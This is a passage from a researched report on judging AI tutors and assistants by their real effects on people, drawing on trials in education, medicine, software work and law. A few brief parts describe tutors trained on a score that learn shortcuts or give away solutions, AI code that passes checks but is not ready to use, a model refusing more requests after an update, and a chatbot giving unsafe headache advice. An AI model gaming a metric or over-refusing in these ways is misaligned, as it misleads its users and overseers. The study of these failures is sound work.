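- when replies took ten seconds longer, students sent 5.2 fewer messages
- for every ten more messages, students got 0.5 more practice problems right at the first attempt
- for every ten more problems right, students gained 5.6 more percentage points.

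They suggest that fast replies may help explain why some models with poor teaching scores still taught as well as people, but the data give this little support. If every link were causal, replying ten seconds faster would raise the final gain by 0.52 × 0.052 × 5.6, or about 0.15 percentage points. The links may not be causal, because students who are learning quickly will also get more practice problems right. Across the 12 models that taught both sections, the rank correlation between reply time and learning was −0.01. None of the three associations was statistically significant in the verbal section.

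StudentBench had no later test, so it can't show whether any of the learning lasted. It also had no group that practiced GRE problems without a tutor, so much of the benefit may have come from the practice. NUMI's trial in Tennessee did include a group that practiced without a tutor, and the AI tutor's extra benefit a week later was small and uncertain.

Handshake AI funded the study and recruited participants through its own platform. The company supplies AI developers with experts who help train and test models, so it has a commercial interest in a new benchmark for teaching. It has published the data and code so others can check the analysis.

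### Scores and learning across twelve models

No published study appears to have reported a correlation between rubric scores and students' learning gains across language models. StudentBench comes closest, because it collected both. Separately, 51 other GRE experts made 2,028 comparisons between pairs of lesson plans without knowing which models had written them. Their ratings clearly separated most of the models and favored Anthropic's, but students' learning gains showed no significant difference among the 12 models (p = 0.755).

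Fewer students disputed the marked answers when the practice problems came from models the experts preferred (rank correlation 0.77), so the experts were noticing a real difference in the problems. Students disputed about 11% of the quantitative problems from OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any model. But students tutored by it gained 13.0 percentage points, close to the 12-model average of 13.8.

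Northcutt and colleagues also searched the transcripts for six behaviors recommended in research on teaching, such as asking students to explain their reasoning or to attempt a problem early. They scored each tutor by how many of the six appeared in an average session. The table compares some of those scores with the learning gains of the tutors' students.

| Tutor | Recommended behaviors present | Learning gain (percentage points) |
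|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest reasoning setting | 87% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between behavior score and learning gain in these published figures is −0.01. Human tutors had the lowest behavior score and one of the higher gains, although the text rules used for scoring were written for typed chat and may not suit spoken lessons.

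A correlation of zero among 12 models is weak evidence that the score is useless, because the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6. Each model's gain also has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, and the best and worst models were only 3.9 points apart. Most of that spread could be chance, which no score can predict. Detecting a two-point difference between two tutors would take roughly 1,000 students for each, and StudentBench had about 160.

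The score may measure things that matter little for learning, or the 12 models may teach so similarly in a single hour that there is almost no difference in learning to predict. In either case, a school that chose among them by teaching score would have had no good reason to expect better results on the second test. Scores might predict learning across a wider range of tutors, including some that teach badly. The Turkish experiment found a large difference between two tutors built on the same model, and most rubrics would probably have ranked those two correctly.

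### Tools that students like

Developers also ask users what they think, which is even cheaper than hiring experts. A Stanford review by Walker and colleagues found that students often enjoy AI tools without learning more from them. In a trial by Kreijkes and colleagues, 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England studied two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Students understood and remembered the least when they used only the chatbot, but they preferred it to taking notes and thought it more helpful.

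Taneja and colleagues found a similar mismatch among 124 adults who studied cell division using a text-only chatbot, a chatbot with pictures, or a textbook search. Participants rated the text-only chatbot as easier and more engaging than the textbook search, but its users had the lowest scores of the three groups. Those whose chatbot had pictures scored higher than the text-only group but not higher than the textbook group. In a smaller German study by Henze and colleagues, student teachers enjoyed analyzing data with a chatbot more than with a spreadsheet and thought the chatbot was more effective, but they learned about the same amount with either.

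Ratings of human help can be mistaken too. In a trial with about 19,000 students in Brazil, Ferman and colleagues gave some students automated feedback on their essays and others the same feedback with human graders added. Students thought the feedback with human graders was better, but those who received it didn't improve their writing any more than the others.

The interactive textbook that Heldreth and colleagues tested got better reviews from students than the ordinary one and produced higher scores several days later. But ratings and learning agree in some trials and disagree in others, so a developer can't tell from a high rating alone whether students learned more.

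One reason for the disagreement may be that learning takes effort, while an easy session feels successful. Kreijkes's results fit this explanation, but those of Cao and colleagues do not. Their students worked harder and felt more encouraged and independent with the chatbot that gave hints before answers, yet they learned less. A pleasant or demanding session is therefore not a reliable sign of a better tutor.

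### Training a tutor to raise its score

A flawed surrogate does more damage when developers use it to train tutors as well as compare them, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises the score, including behavior unrelated to learning. Adak and colleagues describe experiments by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, who trained tutors on simulated students. The tutors gave away more solutions when the researchers put more weight on solving the problem immediately, and fewer of the simulated students finished the problem when the researchers put more weight on good teaching.

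Using a simulated student adds another surrogate, because a program that imitates confusion may not respond to an explanation as a confused person would. Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor can learn shortcuts that work only on the simulator. If the same kind of model also grades the conversation, it may miss the same things the simulator misses.

*The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports that optimizing a model for a teaching metric can make its tutoring worse, even when the metric is better grounded than most. It recommends two checks that need no students:

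- pair test cases that differ in one fact about the learner, and score how far the tutor's decision changes between them
- work out which behavior would earn the highest possible score, and publish it.

Developers shouldn't train on a benchmark if the highest-scoring tutor would repeat one activity or fill in a fixed template regardless of what the student needs. These checks can reveal a bad training target in an afternoon, but a benchmark that passes them could still give a higher score to a tutor that teaches less.

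## AI assistants in medicine, work and daily life

Most people use AI assistants for something other than lessons, such as deciding whether to see a doctor about a headache or finishing some code. Researchers can test these uses much as they test tutors. The trials below used models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the best current models.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that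 might explain the symptoms.

Participants imagined a scenario was happening to them, chose what to do, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

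| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | Roughly 45% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The 45% is an estimate from the published odds of naming a possible cause, which were 1.76 times higher for people without a chatbot. The chatbots made people worse at this and no better at choosing what to do.

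The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the same models' rate when they had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the problem. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

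Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Part of the gap between people and models may come from the scoring, because an answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants also weren't ill and earned just £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than someone who was ill, but the same was true of the people without a chatbot, who did better.

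Bean and colleagues cite similar results for professionals. In one study, doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Developers often test a medical chatbot on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues chose 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used the same models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

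The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. In 300 simulated conversations, these patients did better than real people, choosing the right action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. They were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

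When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real users did only 2 to 3 points better. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. Neither test therefore predicted the outcome, which is the first requirement of a surrogate measure. However, these comparisons are between scenarios. The trial included only three models, whose users did about equally well, so it provides little evidence about whether a model with a higher exam score would help people more.

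Someone judging the models only by their answers to the full scenarios would have greatly overestimated how often users would identify a relevant condition, but would have been less wrong about how often they would choose the right action. The models alone chose the right action just 56% of the time, which should have worried a developer before the public used them. Scoring the models' replies in real conversations would have shown that they mentioned a relevant condition 69% of the time, down from about 95%, but not that users identified one only about a third of the time.

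Newer models may well ask better questions and give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether real users will do better or whether the gap between those scores and users' results will grow.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers failed to notice whether an AI assistant was helping them, even though they know far more about their task than a patient does. The researchers work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They ran the trial from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks on mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the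 developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes (confidence interval 102 to 139) |

The interval is wide, and a slowdown of 2%, at its low end, would hardly matter. The developers' misjudgment is the more robust finding, since even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving they believed they had made.

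Coding benchmarks would not have predicted a slowdown either. METR notes in a summary of its research that AI systems often write code that passes automatic checks but isn't ready to use because of problems with test coverage, formatting or quality. It thinks this helps explain why the tools saved less time than their benchmark scores suggested. A developer on an established project has to fix these problems before the work is finished.

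A trial inside Google had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task, and those with three AI features took about 21% less time, again with a wide margin of error. The two trials used different tools, so comparing them doesn't isolate the reason for the opposite results. But a suggestion plausibly helps engineers with an assigned task more than people who have known their code for five years, and a score for the suggestion alone would not reflect that difference.

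### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

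METR considers the results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. Hours also became harder to count, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

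The experiment was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated that AI saved 6% of the time over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected it to speed up substantially. The developers' expectations evidently had some predictive value, and the tasks they never submitted may have offered even larger savings.

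Surveys are easier to run than experiments that require people to give up their AI tools, but their results are much more optimistic. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, which would mean a time saving of 67%. Part of the gap between the survey and the experiment is because the respondents were different people using later models. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

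METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents said on at least two measures that AI had multiplied the value of their work at least tenfold. METR found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

The survey asked about value separately, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording. Speed and value differ because people take on new tasks when those tasks take less time. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. She has worked ten times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth only an hour of her time, she is no better off.

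METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. If so, someone who concluded from the quality of the code alone that the tools help would now be right, but still couldn't say how much they help.

### Lawyers and programmers without their assistants

An assistant can also change what people can do later without it. Its role is closest to tutoring when the user is trying to learn. According to Contractor and Reyes, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test taken without it. Checking only whether the AI's code worked would not have revealed this.

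Work is a more complicated case, because people learn skills while doing a job that somebody needs done. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. The study's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), assigned about two thirds of the lawyers to receive a specialized AI tool and training, and let them use the tool in their daily work. The plan scheduled this for May to October 2025.

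In Nordqvist (2026), *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, the lawyers drafted parts of a patent from materials about an invention 10 days after the start of the study and again at 90 days. Outside attorneys scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Lawyers with the AI tool wrote better drafts, by 0.34 SD at 10 days and 0.38 SD at 90.

On day 90 the researchers also had all the lawyers review and correct patent drafts without AI. Those who had used the tool for three months did 0.32 SD better than the others, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, so on average the tool had not eroded their skills. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the results by experience. Senior lawyers did 0.45 SD better. Those with less than seven years' experience showed no average gain, although the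 tool had improved their drafts the most. Their scores also varied more, with more good reviews and more poor ones.

Judged by the drafts, the tool appeared to help junior lawyers most. Autor told Fortune that young professionals should beware of an "illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). He and his colleagues suggest that lawyers may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI's help into lasting skill.

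This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 24 junior lawyers did the review without AI, and seven of them were in the comparison group. With groups of 17 and seven, the margin of error is around 0.9 SD in either direction, unless adjusting for earlier scores narrows it. The junior lawyers could easily have gained as much as the senior ones. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full program, and the groups might have become less comparable if dropout differed between them.

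The registered plan also gave the AI group access to the tool during the test tasks, so the researchers seem to have added the review without AI later. It was a good addition, but the difference between junior and senior lawyers needs to be tested again. Google, which employs six of the seven researchers, paid for the experiment and supplied the tool. According to the plan, the AI group was larger partly to meet "Google product user acquisition goals". The attorneys who scored the work didn't know who had used AI, which protects the results from the most obvious bias that Google's involvement could cause.

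Other evidence suggests that people who aren't experts can also keep some of what they gain from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw signs that customer-support agents learned from an AI assistant, and Cruces and colleagues found that adults with less education kept some of their improvement when they did a task without AI. Contractor and Reyes describe the findings on later unassisted work as mixed.

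### Loneliness over four weeks

Some effects of a chatbot build up slowly and have little to do with the quality of any one reply. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or talked to ChatGPT and what kinds of conversation they had. They measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and signs of problematic use.

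People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The experiment can't show whether people would have been less lonely without the chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

Ratings of the replies would not have answered the question either, because the same warm, attentive message might encourage one person to call a friend and make another feel no need to. According to the paper, effects can vary considerably with someone's personality and social life, which a rater who sees only the conversation doesn't know.

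### Which outcome fits which use

A tutor is meant to teach, so the natural way to judge it is to test students without it. But many people who use an assistant don't want to learn. Someone with a bad headache needs the right care today, and will probably have a phone at hand next time too. Bean and colleagues were right to test what people decided with the chatbot's help, because few patients care how well they would do on a quiz about headaches a month later.

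How much a loss of unaided ability matters depends partly on how often people will have to work unaided. If s is the share of later work that someone does with the assistant, then

average change in results = s × (change with the assistant) + (1 − s) × (change without it).

In the Turkish experiment, a plain chatbot raised students' practice scores by 13.7 percentage points and lowered their exam scores by 5.4 points. By this formula, someone who could use the chatbot for more than 28% of similar problems in future would gain overall. An accountant who had the same problems to solve might accept that calculation, but the school would rightly reject it because it set the problems only so that students would learn from them.

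Even if an assistant is always available, a person may need a skill to check its work. A lawyer who uses AI to write a draft still has to find its mistakes, so the patent trial's final task, a review without AI, was a good choice because it measured something close to that skill. In Becker's trial, the developers already knew their projects well and wanted to finish the work, so time was a sensible outcome. It would have been less suitable for someone new to the project, who might finish sooner with AI but understand less of the code.

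*The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains why people may give up a skill they will later need. If an assistant is usually right, following its advice makes sense in each decision, but over many decisions the user loses the practice that builds expertise. In an experiment the paper describes, the rate at which people withheld judgment fell from 35% to 1% when advice from an AI appeared automatically. Rewards for accuracy made people more careful, but those with AI still withheld judgment far less often than those without it. The researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat an assistant that is usually right.

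A trial can measure both people's work and their skill when both matter. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes such an experiment with medical novices at a teaching hospital in China. The researchers gave one group AI help only during training in diagnosis, another only during the diagnostic task that followed, a third at both stages and a fourth at neither. Comparing the groups can separate what people learn by training with AI from the help it gives them during the task.

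| Use | Outcome that fits | Measure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to do about symptoms | The action the person chooses | The model's score on medical exams |
| Finishing work in a familiar field | Time taken and value of the result | The user's own estimate of time saved |
| Learning a library or a profession | A later test without AI | Quality of the work done with AI |
| Talking for company | Loneliness and contact with people over weeks | How warm the replies seem |

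These outcomes can conflict even within one task, because different people have a stake in it. A law firm's client wants a good patent and has little reason to care whether the junior lawyer who drafted it learned anything, but the firm needs that lawyer to be able to review other people's drafts in ten years. A trial that measured only the quality of the drafts would not show whether the lawyer was developing that ability.

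## How to test an AI assistant by its effects on people

Trials are much slower than scoring replies. The argument for running them anyway has four steps:

1. Developers claim that their assistants benefit people.
2. Reply scores support such a claim only if someone has shown that better-scoring replies lead to better outcomes.
3. The way people use an assistant can break the link between good replies and good outcomes.
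4. Developers therefore need to measure some outcomes directly.

### Testing the argument

The first step is easy to confirm. In July 2025 OpenAI introduced study mode for ChatGPT, which asks students guiding questions instead of just giving answers. The company said it designed the mode to "help students learn something — not just finish something", according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). Other claims by developers don't concern people. If a company says only that its new model solves more coding problems than the last one, a benchmark can settle the matter.

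The second step is too strong for judging whether an assistant does harm. We can reject a chatbot that tells someone with bleeding around the brain to lie down in a dark room without running a trial. But a good score is much weaker evidence of benefit, because people might have done just as well without the assistant.

The clearest evidence for the third step comes from trials in which the assistant could do the task and people still learned less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a task that required an unfamiliar programming library. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. On a quiz a few minutes later, without AI, this group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand, a difference of 0.74 SD (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.3). The AI group finished the task about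 two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance.

The conclusion requires some direct measurement, but not a trial of every update. It also depends on a trial being able to give a clear answer at a reasonable cost, and many can't.

Researchers seem to value studies of people more often than they carry them out. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, found this gap in a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee had to give up a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of computational work at under $1,000 per paper. Most respondents came through a single conference and all were volunteers, so they may have been unusually interested in such studies.

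### What to measure, and against what

Random assignment can show that an assistant changed a score, but not that the score represents the benefit the developer claims, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment at Bocconi University in Italy in which more than 1,000 first-year students proposed ways to market the university's merchandise store. Students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher on a five-point scale, but graders were marking work done with ChatGPT, so the scores don't show what the students had learned. Some students also received training in causal reasoning. They came up with a wider range of ideas but got no higher marks, because the rubric covered only two marketing goals. Researchers who used that rubric as their only outcome measure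 would have concluded that the training had no effect.

The task also has to leave room for improvement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that volunteers without AI could mostly complete a laboratory procedure, so no assistant could have raised their success rate much.

The right delay before the test depends on the claim being tested. If a company says its assistant builds lasting skill, a same-day quiz is not enough. Anthropic, which published Shen and Tamkin's trial, acknowledges that an immediate quiz may not predict longer-term skill. A test months later would be more relevant, but more participants would drop out before taking it.

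Choosing a comparison group has become harder as AI has spread. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. Some had given the comparison group ordinary internet search, and others had provided human experts or different software. The right comparison depends on what the trial is meant to find out. A university deciding whether to buy a course assistant should compare it with whatever its students already use, which probably includes a free chatbot. To measure the effect of having AI rather than none, researchers must keep the comparison group from using it. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants could admit to cheating without penalty.

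When adults use an assistant alone, a trial can randomize them individually, which gives the most precise result for a given number of people. Trials in schools usually need cluster randomization, which assigns whole classes or schools at random.

### Records, registration and independence

Researchers should keep usage logs, which can help explain a result, as Khanmigo's message records did in Tennessee. Logs can't replace a comparison group, though.

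Researchers should also publicly register their main outcome and planned analysis before they collect data. If an assistant has no effect and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. AI conferences do not require registration, according to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening* (2025).

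A developer has a financial interest in the result and often controls the product, the logs and the decision to publish. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews were not expected to be made public, for commercial or security reasons. Outside researchers can reduce this problem by doing the random assignment, marking and analysis themselves. They also need a contract, signed before anyone knows the result, that lets them publish whatever they find.

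*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for reporting the result, in which a claim names the people, the access they were assigned, the outcome, the comparison, the period and the effect size with its confidence interval. For the Tennessee trial, such a claim would be much narrower than "AI tutoring works" and might read: "Among middle school students behind in mathematics, assignment to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised standardized test scores by an estimated 0.06 SD over a school year (−0.01 to 0.13), compared with the usual remedial sessions."

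### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its probability of producing a statistically significant result if the true effect is a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups of individually assigned people,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect size)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect an effect of 0.10 SD, Kraft's median for school programs, a trial needs about 1,570 people per group.

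Assigning whole classes to groups, rather than individual students, raises the number of students needed. Suppose that each class has 25 students and that 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes, though this share would differ between schools and tests. The trial then needs 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6 times as many students, or about 7,200 per group, which is nearly 290 classes. Testing students before the trial can reduce this number considerably, because it lets researchers account for differences that existed at the start.

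| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.25 SD, individuals assigned | 250 |
| Effect of 0.10 SD, individuals assigned | 1,570 |
| Same, with a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 | 2,660 |
| Effect of 0.10 SD on users, but only half the people use the tool | 6,300 |
| Effect of 0.10 SD, classes of 25 assigned | 7,200 |
| Same, if an earlier test explains half the variation within and between classes | 3,600 |

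*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the stricter threshold for new claims about AI, which would make false positives rarer but require a sample about 70% larger. Low use increases the required sample even more. If only 15% of people used an assistant, as at Maryland, and it raised their scores by 0.10 SD, the average effect would be 0.015 SD. Detecting that would take about 70,000 people per group.

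Most trials of AI's effects on people are far smaller. The studies in Paskov's interviews had a median of 110 participants. A trial with two groups of 55 has 80% power only for effects of at least 0.53 SD. When a trial this small finds a significant effect, the estimate is likely to be too high, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant. Shen and Tamkin's estimate of 0.74 SD may be too high for this reason.

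### Large trials that settle little

Trials with thousands of students can also be inconclusive. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, examined 141 trials with 1.2 million students. The Education Endowment Foundation in England and a US government center had commissioned the trials under rules that required independent evaluators and publication of every result. The average effect was only 0.06 SD, and the average 95% confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide.

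For each trial, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data would be if the program worked than if it did nothing. They called a trial uninformative if its Bayes factor was between one third and three. By that standard, 40% of the trials were uninformative, 38% supported no effect and 23% supported a benefit. The Bayes factor depends on the effect size one expects from a program that works, but the wide confidence intervals are a problem regardless.

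Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, extended the analysis of the English trials through 2025 and found no appreciable improvement in precision. Larger trials would be more precise, but Lortie-Forgues and Inglis doubted that they were affordable, because the English foundation already spent about £500,000 per trial.

A trial with 10,000 users is much more practical for a chatbot company than for a school district, because the company can randomly assign individual users, provide the assistant at little extra cost and test people online. The company would still have to persuade users to take a test later, and it might find that its product's effect is as small as most of those found in schools.

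Sims and colleagues recommend narrower tests and cheaper preliminary experiments. If an assistant raises scores by 0.17 SD on a narrow test and 0.10 on a broad one, in line with Kraft's medians, the narrow test needs only about a third as many people. A narrow test is a sensible way to find out whether an assistant teaches anything, but a company that claims broader benefits should still have to show them on a broader test.

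Sims and colleagues also describe the costly failure of an English program that gave children exercises to speed up their handwriting, so that they could concentrate on what they wrote. Large trials found no improvement in the children's writing or in their handwriting speed. A small preliminary experiment might have prevented this failure by showing that the exercises didn't make handwriting faster. Similarly, a developer could check whether students ever ask a tutor for help before testing whether the help raises exam scores.

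### Objections to outcome trials

An AI model may change before a trial ends. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an unannounced update. If participants use different versions, researchers may not know what they have tested. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available for the length of a study. If everyone gets the same update at once, the trial can still validly estimate the effect of a product that changes over time.

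But neither solution makes an old result current. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model within hours, but they need new participants for a trial. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, suggest that schools instead ask whether a tool gives students more of the experiences already known to help them, such as personalized instruction and substantive discussion. This is a reasonable first filter, but it would probably have let through Khanmigo, which most students rarely talked to. Trials are more likely to stay relevant if they test a design choice, such as whether a tutor withholds answers, because developers face the same choice with each new model.

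A trial tests whether a tool is useful, so the objection that it unfairly withholds a useful tool assumes the answer. The comparison group can also receive the tool later, as the comparison schools in Maine did with ASSISTments. The objection is stronger when people already depend on an assistant, because taking it away may harm them and many will refuse to take part. Companies also need consent and ethical review. Some researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues cited Facebook's experiment on users' emotions as an ethical failure, and others said that companies and nonprofits often lack formal ethics review.

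Test scores are an incomplete measure of students' welfare, because an assistant might raise them while making students less curious or more anxious. That is a good reason to measure curiosity and anxiety too, but it doesn't make reply scores a better substitute. Researchers have to decide in advance which outcome matters most, or a developer could choose whichever one improved.

The objection that averages hide rare harms is largely correct. If none of the 1,570 people using an assistant in a trial suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 520 (the usual approximation for the upper 95% limit is three divided by the number of people). Across 10 million users, that would be more than 19,000 people. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 people in each group. Even when a trial finds an average benefit, developers therefore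 still need incident reports and direct tests of whether a model gives dangerous replies.

### Cheaper designs

Companies often release new features gradually. They could choose who gets them first by lottery, and researchers could then compare early users with those still waiting. One of Paskov's interviewees considered this a missed opportunity, since it has little downside when a company can't give the feature to everyone at once. The comparison ends when the last group gets the feature, so a six-week rollout can't show effects after a year unless some users agree to wait longer.

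When everyone already has an assistant, researchers can randomly encourage some people to use it, for instance with training or reminders. Suppose that encouragement raises use from 40% to 60% and average test scores by 0.02 SD. Then

effect on people who used it because of the encouragement = 0.02 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.10 SD.

This avoids taking the tool away from anyone, but it assumes that the encouragement affects scores only by increasing use. A reminder that also prompts students to open their textbooks would violate that assumption. The design also needs 25 times as many people as a trial in which everyone in one group uses the tool and nobody in the other does. In this example, that is about 39,000 people per group.

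Researchers could also avoid random assignment by matching users with similar nonusers. Sims and colleagues cite a comparison of this method with randomized trials of 14 programs in English primary schools, in which the typical bias was 0.03 SD. That is small, but it is half the average effect in large trials. They warn that this evidence comes from programs that schools chose, and that bias is much harder to remove when individual students choose. People usually decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so matching is riskier for assistants than for school programs.

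For routine decisions, a series of short trials is more practical. A company could randomly assign volunteers to use one of two versions of an assistant for an hour, then test them a week later without the assistant. About 250 people per version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. These trials would not detect smaller differences or effects that build up over months, so the company would still need an occasional longer trial.

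Those longer trials could also show which quick measures to trust. Researchers would record reply scores, short-term test results and long-term outcomes for several quite different versions of the assistant, then check which quick measure was highest for the version with the best long-term outcomes. A quiz a week later seems more promising than a rating of the replies, because it reflects how people used the assistant. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison as models and users change.

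### What developers and evaluators have published

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* said that longer-term studies of learning would follow. In March 2026, about seven months after study mode launched, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* reported a trial with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Some students used one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. The others used resources such as Google and YouTube, with Google's AI summaries turned off.

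Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, in relative terms. In neuroscience, where technical problems cut into their study time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI said the early results gave it confidence that this style of AI can improve learning. The microeconomics result is encouraging, but the company gave no effect size in standard deviations and had not finished its analysis. The trial also had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the guiding questions helped or whether any chatbot would have done as well.

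OpenAI argues that exams miss changes in motivation, persistence and other abilities, and is developing a set of measures with the University of Tartu in Estonia and researchers at Stanford. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a post on a Durham University website, was skeptical of a company inventing a new measure for its own product. The set does include standard third-party tests and can use exam results, but several of its other measures use AI to grade students' conversations with ChatGPT. Those measures can't be used to directly compare students with and without ChatGPT, because students without it have no conversations to grade.

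A randomized trial of these measures in Estonia is planned to include nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. The country's national AI program made its learning app available to all its students in late January 2026. Apolitical, a website for public officials, reported that 7,700 students had activated accounts by March and that just under half of those used the app each week. It said the first findings on learning were due later in the year. If use stayed that low, even a trial this large could miss a worthwhile effect on the students who used the app.

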